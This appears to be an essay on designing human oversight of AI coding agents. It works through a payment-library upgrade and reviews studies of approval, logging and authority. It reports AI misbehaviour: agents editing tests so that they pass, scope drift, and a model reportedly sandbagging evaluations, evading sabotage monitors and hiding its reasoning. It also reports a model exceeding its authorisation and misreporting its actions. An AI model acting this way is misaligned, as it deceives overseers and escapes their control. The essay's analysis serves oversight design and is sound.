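The new version behaves differently in two ways. The old one calculated tax on the whole order and rounded it once, while the new one rounds the tax on each item. For three items at $1.16 with 10% tax, the old version charges 35 cents of tax and the new one 36. The new version also retries a payment automatically if the payment company doesn't answer in time. The shop's code already does this, so together they could charge a customer twice.

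With the colours of the 2014 method, the table might look like this:

| Required capacity | Agent performs | Developer supports | Developer performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every use of the library | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Decide which behaviour changes are acceptable | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Edit the code | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Judge whether the tests would catch a fault | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
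| Release the new version | Green, with required permission | Orange, for the permission | Green | Green |

The agent can search the shop's code reliably, so it needs little help to find where the library is used. It is rated orange for deciding which changes are acceptable. It can read the release notes and describe the one-cent difference, but the code doesn't show whether the shop's accountants will tolerate that difference. The developer either knows this or can ask the accountants.

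The agent edits quickly but makes some mistakes, and a developer who reads the edits will catch some of them. The shop's tests use a stand-in for the payment company that always responds immediately, so they pass even if the new code would charge a customer twice when the real company is slow. The agent or the developer might notice this, but neither would notice it every time.

The agent can run the release command, but the shop's rules require someone's permission. The orange cell beside it means only that the agent has to wait, and the colours don't show who may authorise a release.

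The two right-hand columns show how the agent can help the developer. A developer deciding alone which changes to accept can consider only the ones they have noticed, but the agent can list all of them from the release notes. This list is just as useful when the agent does the editing, though a designer who considered only that arrangement could easily leave it out.

### Requirements for two of the rows

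The row about acceptable changes has an orange performer and an orange supporter, so the developer's help is required. The developer can't decide whether a change is acceptable without knowing about it, so the agent must show them each change in behaviour, with an example such as the 35 and 36 cents, and the places in the shop's code that it affects. The agent must also be able to see which changes the developer has accepted and which are still open. Both are observability requirements.

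To be predictable, the agent must stop at every undecided change and never choose a default. To be directable, it must let the developer accept the new rounding and turn off the new retries, and it must apply each answer separately in its edits.

In the tests row, both partners are yellow, so help is optional, but a double charge is serious enough to justify it. The developer must be able to see which changed behaviours have no test. A message that all tests passed does not show this. The agent must report every test it alters or deletes, because it could make the tests pass by editing them. The developer must be able to name a fault, such as a late answer from the payment company, and have the agent write a test for it before continuing. The agent can also direct the developer, by asking for access to the payment company's trial system.

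Mutation testing would cover much of this. The agent deliberately adds the double charge to a copy of the code and runs the tests. If they all pass, the developer knows the tests would miss the fault, without having to read any test code.

### "The agent edits, the developer approves"

A function allocation for the same job could be as short as "the agent edits, the developer approves". Some tools use this division by default. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

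Everyone on the team can remember the short version, and it makes clear who acts and where the work stops, neither of which the table's 20 cells show.

The table also doesn't show how often the agent will interrupt the developer. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the upgrade produces 60 requests and the developer spends 15 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 15 minutes. Most of the requests are for harmless steps, and the few that matter are mixed in with them. Users can avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that must be set up for each new capability. They can also switch the prompts off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

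The allocation treats "approve" as one job, though it covers several. Accepting a rounding rule takes knowledge of the business, accepting an edit takes a careful reading of the code, and accepting a command takes a guess about its effects. The allocation also puts the developer's contribution at the end, so the developer sees the rounding question as one changed line among many files, after the agent has built on its own answer. A designer working from the interdependence table would have the agent stop at the two open changes and at the release, so the developer would face three requests that all deserve attention. The allocation has no place for the agent's list of changes, because it gives the agent only the job of editing.

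People seem to treat reviewing code and approving actions differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Just over half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that chance could easily explain.

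Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suggest that better-informed developers may instead rely on watching the agent and interrupting it. The answers are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible. The researchers also discarded most of their 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. This screening may have removed some honest answers and missed some false ones.

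### What developers can see

An agent's activity log, which records the commands it ran and the files it changed, is the most direct form of observability. Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Yet when Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 35% of the 175 usable answers were about seeing what the agent does and why. One respondent wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".

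Developers may neglect logs partly because a list of events is hard to use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents need links from sources to claims and from approvals to effects, as well as a trace of which event led to which. In the payment example, a plain log would record that the agent edited a file at 10:42. A log with these links would also connect that edit to the developer's decision to accept the new rounding. If the accountants later objected, the developer could find every edit based on that decision.

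Logs also matter because developers often don't watch agents as they work. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. Some planned other tasks while they waited, and one said he might watch YouTube.

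Observability also includes what the agent can see of the developer. An agent that can't tell whether anyone is watching can't know whether the developer's silence means consent. A designer could have the agent treat silence as absence and stop at open decisions, or have the developer mark when they are away.

Agents also generate text, often called a chain of thought, as they reason about what to do. One of Park and colleagues' participants read it to spot errors early. This text is the closest a developer can get to seeing the agent's intentions, but it helps only to the extent that it matches what the model then does.

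OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's monitorability decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or a monitoring program can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Astra is better at controlling what its reasoning contains and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

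OpenAI notes that most of the findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and concluded that the risk is probably limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI nevertheless says it takes the trend seriously. Several of its researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that, as Gizmodo reports, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents.

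These tests check for concealment. A developer who wants to know which rounding rule the agent assumed has a much simpler question, and may still find the answer in the agent's reasoning most of the time. But the developer can't treat the reasoning as a full record of what the agent intends. The mechanisms in the payment example don't depend on the reasoning. The list of changes has a fixed form that the developer can check against the release notes, and the deliberate double charge tests the code itself.

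### Predicting an agent

Current agents are good at many tasks but still fail at some of them without warning. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent proposes mathematical models of how materials behave and another inspects them. Without any checks, Claude Opus 4.7, a leading AI model at the time, proposed physically invalid models about one time in ten.

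The designers responded by making inspection compulsory, because they considered it unsafe to let the proposing agent decide whether its own work needed inspecting. The payment agent must stop at *every* open change for the same reason. If it asked only when in doubt, it would miss the mistakes it made confidently, as Fong's robot did.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that copies of one model tend to share errors, so a second copy checking the work may approve the first one's mistakes. Some developers use different models for this or similar reasons. In one online discussion that Park and colleagues studied, a developer had Claude write a plan and OpenAI's Codex criticise it until the two agreed. Two different models can still agree on a wrong answer if, for example, neither knows the accountants' view on rounding.

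Developers are often surprised by how much an agent does, as well as by its errors. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky or destructive command. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they were so uncertain how much it would do. Some also misunderstood when they had to take over. The hesitation suggests that people may not use an ability the agent has if they can't predict what it will do.

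People learn what to expect of an agent by using it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is plenty of time to learn how it behaves, but a new version can suddenly behave differently. OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

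These results come from the company's own tests. If they are accurate, one update made the model more predictable in an important respect but its reasoning less observable. A developer who read Sol's reasoning to catch it straying would have less need for that check with Astra, but the check would also be less reliable.

### Steering an agent during the work

Of the three properties, current agents probably do best on directability, because people can redirect them in ordinary language at almost any point. Developers use this in several ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the work starts, planning with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. They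 argue that earlier research concentrated on reacting to the agent and evaluating its output, whereas the first two kinds happen before the agent has done anything wrong.

Park and colleagues describe the planning in more detail, starting from Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. With coding agents, the developer's plan is usually also the agent's instructions, so the initial teaching is part of the planning. Developers revise the plan with the agent until it matches what they want. Some write a "change contract" listing the files the agent may touch, the expected behaviour and what must not change. Others have the agent question them until its understanding has no gaps. This last practice is an example of directability running from the machine to the person, and in the payment example it would bring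 up the rounding question before the agent edits anything.

Developers can send the agent further instructions while it runs. If they see a fundamental problem, they stop it and go back to planning. After reviewing the result, they either tell the agent what to correct or fix the code themselves, often because that is quicker. They can also write lessons from their corrections into files that the agent will read on later tasks.

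An agent may accept an instruction and later depart from it. The 102 Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed include complaints that agents invent or change the criteria for success partway through a task. One developer described "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent builds on its own earlier assumptions with each fix. By the tenth correction, the work may no longer resemble the plan, and it may be easier for the developer to start again from a fresh plan.

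Experienced users seem to prefer interrupting an agent to approving its steps in advance. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions in a February 2026 report. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to notes on the same report at jc-aiwiki, users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40% of sessions and interrupted more often, with the rate of interruptions rising from 5% to about 9%.

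Interrupting works only if the developer is watching and has time to act. It suits file edits, which the developer can undo, but not a second charge to a customer's card, which goes through before anyone can react. Undoing is a kind of directability that works after the fact, and Johnson and colleagues do not list it separately. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and 19% of the answers about granting more autonomy mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes.

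Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people gave agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. People seem to set an agent's freedom largely by personal habit, whereas an interdependence analysis would lead a designer to give the agent more freedom in some rows than in others, whoever the developer is. However, most of the variation came from neither source, and part of it may come from individual developers who adjust to the task in their own ways.

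Testing received high autonomy ratings most often, from 53% of the developers who rated it. High autonomy is risky here if the same agent writes the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding can end up in both. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. In the payment example, such a developer would release code that charges the customer twice.

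Steering also takes effort. In the survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. More displays and stopping points would add to this load unless they replaced something. An interdependence analysis table has no column for mental load.

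### Levels, roles and patterns of collaboration

Researchers on AI agents have revived the idea of levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five, named after the role that the user plays. They show how the same agent, with the same tools and request, could work at any of them. Applied to the payment library, the roles would look roughly like this:

| Level and user's role | Who does what in the upgrade | How the developer can change its course |
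|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The developer plans the upgrade, and the agent helps on request | Directly, since the agent acts only when told |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and edit, in parallel | By editing the plan or taking over any part |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and edits, and asks about rounding and retries | By answering, commenting, or pausing the agent |
| 4. Approver | The agent does everything but asks for passwords and for approval of the release | By approving or rejecting |
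| 5. Observer | The agent upgrades and releases, and the developer can read the log | Only with an emergency off-switch |

This scale is more useful to a designer than the condensed ten levels of 1978 because it lists controls and open questions for each level. At level 4, for instance, Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users from approving everything without thinking. They separate autonomy from capability, much as Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-directedness from self-sufficiency.

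A single level still cannot describe the payment upgrade, because the upgrade needs a collaborator for the rounding decision, a consultant or approver for the edits, and an approver for the release. A designer could assign a level to each row, but would first have to work out the rows, much as in interdependence analysis.

The scale also ties working alone to being hard to steer. By definition, the user of a level 5 agent can give it no input except to switch it off. Coactive design separates the two, so a machine could do an entire job unaided and still accept a correction at any moment. The experienced Claude Code users come close to this. They let the agent run without approvals, as an observer would, but interrupt it more often, which an observer cannot do.

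Feng and colleagues also propose a test to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches a chosen score. The least involvement needed to reach that score determines the level. The level therefore depends on capability, although Feng and colleagues set out to separate the two. The test also ignores soft interdependence. An agent that barely reaches the score alone would count as level 5, even if asking its user a single question would have made the result much better.

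When Wu and colleagues piloted their survey with the five roles, participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. This is a stronger objection to using the roles in a questionnaire than in design, where people have longer to think.

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring progress by how well agents work with people rather than by how independent they are. They observe that most research has people correct agents, and they want agents to monitor people's work and offer timely suggestions too. This matches the case for filling in both role alternatives. They also criticise evaluations that ignore the human partner's workload. Part of their argument is that current agents invent facts and misread vague requests, which will matter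 less as agents improve. The case for having the developer decide about rounding will still hold, because even a perfect programmer would have to ask.

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, classifies joint work by how independently the AI works and how often it takes the initiative, which gives four patterns:

- instruction, for knowledge that the person has not yet put into words
- delegation, for well-understood, self-contained tasks
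- assistance, for the routine parts of demanding work
- co-creation, for tasks that need several perspectives

A developer might settle the rounding question by instruction and then delegate the edits. Weiss notes that delegation frees the person for other work but makes them lose oversight, and he recommends reviewing at least a sample of the output. In his patterns, he assumes that the user is an expert who can judge the result. He also starts from the claim that people and AI do better together than alone, which is too simple given Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses.

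These collaboration frameworks explain well why a developer should stay involved, but they are less specific than the five levels about which controls to build. Neither kind of framework breaks a job into the capacities it requires, a step that interdependence analysis could add to both. None of these works compares teams that used its framework with teams that didn't, so for now the choice between them rests on argument.

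### When the ratings go out of date

The payment table describes one agent at one time, and coding agents change within months. A rating may also be wrong from the start. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. According to the jc-aiwiki notes, the longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping at each new release. So users and the product probably contributed to the change, along with better models.

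A new model changes the agent's columns, both as performer and as supporter. It also changes the developer's supporting column, because the value of a person's help depends on what the agent gets wrong. In the payment table, these columns contain 15 of the 20 cells. The developer's own performance stays the same at first, but it can change slowly if the developer gets out of practice at editing.

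Better models would change some rows more than others, though. Editing is the most likely to turn green. The decision about rounding depends on what the accountants accept, so a better model would help only a little. Writing the shop's accounting rules into a file that the agent reads would move that row towards yellow, even with the same model. The agent would still need permission however capable it became.

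For a similar problem, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. If a change to the model, tools or setting invalidates the certificate, the developer must renew it, perhaps through a quicker procedure if the change is small. A team could apply the same idea to its table by recording the model version and tools beside the ratings and rechecking the affected rows after each change.

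Rechecking takes more evidence than people might expect. Suppose an agent used to make a serious mistake in one edit out of ten, and the new version makes none on 20 old tasks. If the new version were no better, it would still have about a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without one (0.9²⁰). The team would need 29 clean results to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 for a mistake made in one edit out of 100. A team that upgrades its agent every few months may not have time for this, and would do better to keep the yellow rating and the support that goes with it.

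Keeping old support can waste the developer's time, since reading every edit finds nothing once the agent stops making mistakes in its edits. If nobody rechecks the support, the developer may also come to trust a display that has become less informative, as with Astra's reasoning. In *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, Wu and Or (2025) similarly argue that the right mode of collaboration shifts as tasks and expertise develop, and so criticise an evaluation scheme that sorts collaboration into human-led, AI-led and hybrid modes. They propose a theoretical design to replace it but don't test it.

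Requirements can remain after the colours change. If the agent becomes reliable at editing, the shop can stop reviewing each edit but will still want the list of behaviour changes, because the developer still has to choose between 35 and 36 cents. A designer can therefore put the most effort into support for rows that a better model won't change, and use simple, easily removed support for the rest.

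## Authority and accountability in a table of capacities

The payment upgrade ends with a release, which requires someone's permission under the shop's rules. The agent's cell is green for running the release command, and the developer's supporting cell is orange because the agent has to wait for permission. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich handled permission this way in their 2018 version of the method. A person's cell would also be orange if a robot needed their help to lift a heavy load.

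Using the same colour for needing approval and needing help makes some sense, because in both cases the designer has to work out how the person learns that the machine is waiting, what they need to see, and how their answer or help reaches the machine. An approval request that nobody notices holds up the work just as missing help does.

But a missing permission doesn't stop the work the way a missing skill does. If nobody helps the robot, the load stays on the floor, whereas the agent can still run the command without permission. Orange usually means that the work can't go ahead without help, but here it means that the work shouldn't go ahead without approval. A designer can enforce this by keeping the release password from the agent until someone approves.

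Capacity and authority also differ in who can supply them. Anyone strong enough can help lift a load, but only someone with the authority can permit a software release. A visiting engineer from another company may understand the new code better than anyone at the shop and still have no right to approve it. A more capable machine would still need permission, and whoever grants it can limit it to one release or withdraw it the same afternoon.

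Each cell also has only one colour. The developer whose permission the agent needs might notice that the release is due on a Friday evening, when nobody is available to deal with complaints. Help that makes the work more reliable is marked yellow, but the developer's cell is already orange because the permission is required. The designer could put "authorise the release" in its own row and mark the agent red. This is clearer, though the red cell may mislead engineers into looking for a model that would turn it green. The new row also stretches the definition of capacity, which does not cover rights.

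Vetoes fit the colours even less well. Someone who may stop a release isn't needed for it to go ahead, so their cell can't be orange. The nearest match is yellow, but that colour is for a person who may only offer advice, and the agent can ignore advice but not a veto.

The old levels of automation dealt better with authority and accountability. Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's levels assume some capability and specify who is responsible for starting the machine's behaviour, ending it or intervening in it. Goodrich and colleagues also describe coactive design as a way of building a "social contract" between people and robots that maximises what the team can do. A contract with only that aim would give each decision to whoever makes it best, but people often assign decisions differently. For example, a patient decides whether to have an operation, although the surgeon knows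 more about it.

### The people whom the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats ability and authority as separate requirements. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely.

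Much of this list resembles observability and directability, so an interdependence analysis could help a provider meet its requirements. One item is about the overseers themselves, who have to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. The table can at most record this tendency as a yellow rating for the person.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which it calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants. A recruiter who can see that a ranking is unfair but has orders to follow it has competence without authority. A director who may overrule the ranking but doesn't know how the program works has authority without competence. An interdependence analysis table would reveal the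 director's problem, because it rates people's capacity to judge the ranking. It would mark the recruiter green, because it doesn't record whether they have the authority to overrule it.

The Act also splits the work between the provider and the employer. The provider designs the program and could fill in the table, but each employer chooses its own overseers, and Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their staff for oversight. The provider therefore can't know who will have the authority in any particular office, so if the table had a column for authority, each employer would have to complete it.

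For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A designer could add both people to the table and colour both orange, but the colours would not show that the two checks must be separate. A second person who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it.

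Neither article applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. An online shop's payment upgrade would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to decide for itself who may approve a release.

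### The case for a single owner

Function allocation gives each function one owner, who knows the job is theirs. When work is shared, it can be unclear who is responsible. In the payment table, the agent and the developer are both marked yellow for judging whether the tests would catch a fault, but the colours don't show which of them has to do it.

In an invented example, one careful person catches 80% of faults, and two people who check independently with the same care catch 96%. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, fewer than the one careful person catches alone. The pair does better than one careful person only if each catches more than about 55%.

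Another reason for professions to name an owner is that somebody has to answer for the result. For example, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) note in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that scientific publishing guidance places accountability mainly with human authors, reviewers and editors. They add that the standard labels for who did what on a paper may not show who authorised the important decisions. Readers might learn who ran an analysis but not who decided to leave an experiment out.

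A named owner may still have little control. Zheng and colleagues write that approval means something only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and overrule or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the approver may take the blame for something they could not control. They also report that giving people explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved joint performance.

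The recruiter could easily end up in this position. If the employer gives her two hours to approve 400 rankings, she has 18 seconds for each, and her name goes on every decision although she has made hardly any of them. As with the payment upgrade, an allocation that reads "recruiter approves" would not show this, while an interdependence analysis would require the designer to ask what she needs to judge a ranking.

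One person can answer for a decision while others help with it. On an airliner, the captain answers for the flight, and the first officer, the air traffic controllers and the automation support the captain's decisions. A designer can therefore name one person who answers for each decision and still fill in the supporter's column for everyone else.

### Tools or teammates

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, thinks machines are better designed as powerful tools under human control than as teammates. As Zheng and colleagues summarise his argument, a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure itself, but the person still chooses what to photograph and when. The camera is hard to place on the ten-level scale, where the person has less say as the computer does more.

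The tool view also suits the need for someone to answer for the result. People don't expect a camera to take responsibility for a bad picture. If a designer presents a machine as a colleague, its users may expect it to have a colleague's judgment and to share the blame.

Johnson and Vera (2019) take the teammate side in *No AI Is an Island*, arguing that AI developers should build systems that are competent at teamwork. They present this as a way to choose which abilities to build and how, rather than as one more ability to add. Lyons and Sycara take the comparison with human teams further in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. Drawing on research into how people work together, they argue that the social elements of human teams are also central to teams of people and autonomous machines.

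Coactive design doesn't depend on that stronger claim. It concerns how partners can support each other, and a partner can give a great deal of support without having an equal say. A guide dog steers its owner around dangers and is trained to refuse a command that would take the owner into traffic, but the owner decides where they are going. Fong's robot had no equal say either, because its operator's answers determined what it did next.

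Both sides want people to be able to see what a machine is doing and correct it, and Shneiderman's separation of control from automation is close to the distinction that Johnson and colleagues draw between self-directedness and self-sufficiency. They differ more over initiative, meaning whether a machine should interrupt people, give them things to do or decline an order. Coactive designers look for opportunities for this when they swap the roles in the table. A designer of tools has reason to be reluctant, since a machine that asks for help adds to people's work, and people may give way too easily to something they regard as a colleague. On the other hand, a crew with ice on the wing needs a machine that will interrupt them.

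Researchers could partly test whether the word "teammate" does any harm by giving two groups the same machine, describing it to one as a tool and to the other as a teammate, and comparing how carefully each group checks the machine's work.

### Partners who exceed their permission

A good teammate also keeps to what the team has agreed. Coactive design assumes this, because its idea of joint activity is based on people who share a goal and have made something like the Basic Compact. The Delft version of the table can represent a partner that is unwilling to do all it could, but neither it nor the original table can represent one that exceeds its authority.

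OpenAI met this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority to do without checking back for instructions, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

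According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing one. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the cause and use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

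These accounts rest largely on an interview with one OpenAI executive and give no failure rates, so they don't show how often the model overstepped. They also don't show that it had aims of its own, since an agent that is too eager to finish would behave in much the same way. Such an agent would share the user's goal completely and still ignore the user's limits, so a shared goal is not enough to make a partner safe to rely on.

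A model like this could have more green performer cells in an interdependence analysis table than its predecessor, and the designer might remove support that now seemed unnecessary. But a more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within limits. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier, better at staying within limits than the model before it, and then GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. So a team that rechecks its table after each upgrade needs to test both how well the agent does the work and whether it respects its permissions.

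Inaccurate reports cause trouble elsewhere in the table, because observability depends on a partner's signals being true. A developer who reads that the agent changed three files, when it changed five, may not realize the report is wrong. The agent's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Designers can reduce the problem by taking the record of actions from the computers on which the agent works, not from the agent's own account. The locked password helps similarly, because the shop doesn't have to rely on the agent to wait.

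People can also act carelessly or in bad faith. Article 14 requires human oversight to address the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use. An employee might use an agent to reach records they have no right to see, and the agent might give the support it was designed to give. The two would look well matched in the table, because it covers how partners can help each other but not whether the work should be allowed.

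### Recording authority separately

Two proposals from 2026 describe authority separately from the work. Zheng and colleagues list the activities in a scientific project, the people or AI agents who perform each one, and who has authority over the resulting decisions. They define authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a decision or action with consequences. They attach it to particular actions, including proposing, executing, approving, redirecting, stopping and reassigning. An AI agent acting as a critic, for instance, might find a flaw in an experiment without having the authority to stop it.

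Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, propose a general scheme for describing how people and AI agents develop software together. In their scheme, a capability is an ability that a task requires, and authority is a separate matter of four permissions:

- to carry out a task
- to break a task into smaller ones
- to start a new task without being asked
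- to change how the team works, such as who takes part

An agent's permissions can vary with the task, the circumstances and how the team has agreed to work. Separate constraints can also apply, such as requiring human approval before anyone deploys new software.

Hasan and colleagues then sort the permissions into five levels, from a passive tool to an "autonomous orchestrator", and so bring back a weakness of the older scales. An agent either has or lacks each of the four permissions, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations are possible. The five levels cover only four of these, because the two lowest both grant none. No level fits an agent that watches a shop's website and may open a repair task but may not carry it out. The four permissions don't include approving or stopping someone else's work, so the scheme has to express these through constraints and rules for making decisions.

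Zheng and colleagues' list of actions is easier to join to the interdependence analysis table, because a designer can use it one decision at a time. For the payment upgrade, the added part might look like this, with invented job titles:

| Decision | May propose | May approve | May stop it | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new rounding | Agent, developer | Head of accounts | Head of accounts | Head of accounts |
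| Change the code in the listed files | Agent, developer | Developer | Developer, release manager | Developer |
| Release the new version | Agent, developer | Release manager | Anyone, including the agent | Release manager |

The last column has one name in each row, as in a function allocation, but the coloured table still shows everyone who could help. The agent may stop a release but not approve one. A needless pause does the shop little harm, and Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine and reversible actions more freely than costly or risky ones.

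Reading the two tables together reveals problems that neither shows alone. The release manager approves the release, so the designer has to ask whether the manager can judge it. A manager who is orange for judging the tests needs the result of the deliberate double charge in a form they can understand, or their approval is only a formality. If someone answers for a decision but is missing from the "may stop it" column, the designer should add them or name someone else to answer for it. If the agent is green for an action that it may not approve, such as running the release command, the shop needs a lock that prevents the agent from taking that action without approval.

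The coloured table also helps to show influence that formal authority can hide. Zheng and colleagues observe that whoever controls which options people see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. The agent draws up the list of behaviour changes, so if it leaves out the new rounding, the head of accounts never gets to decide on it. If the table shows that only the agent compiles the list, the designer can have the developer check the list against the release notes.

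Someone also needs the right to change the arrangement. Interdependence analysis often leaves several workflows open, and the colours don't show who may switch from one to another. Zheng and colleagues treat reassigning an activity as another action that needs an authorised person, and Hasan and colleagues' fourth permission serves the same purpose. The shop could let the developer take the editing back from the agent at any time, but require the release manager's consent before the agent takes on anything new.

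The joined table takes more work to fill in. With four parties (the agent, the developer, the head of accounts and the release manager), a full interdependence analysis would have 16 cells in each row, or 80 for the five rows of the payment table, compared with 20 for the agent and the developer alone. It would take less work to leave the coloured table as it is and check only whether each approver can judge what they approve.

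Neither proposal has much evidence. Zheng and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the relationships they propose in real scientific work, and Hasan and colleagues call theirs a vision and illustrate it with a single tool. Keeping the two tables separate has at least one practical advantage, because permissions and abilities change at different times. If the head of accounts goes on leave, the shop can put a deputy's name in the authority table without rerating the agent, though it should check that the deputy knows enough to decide about the rounding.
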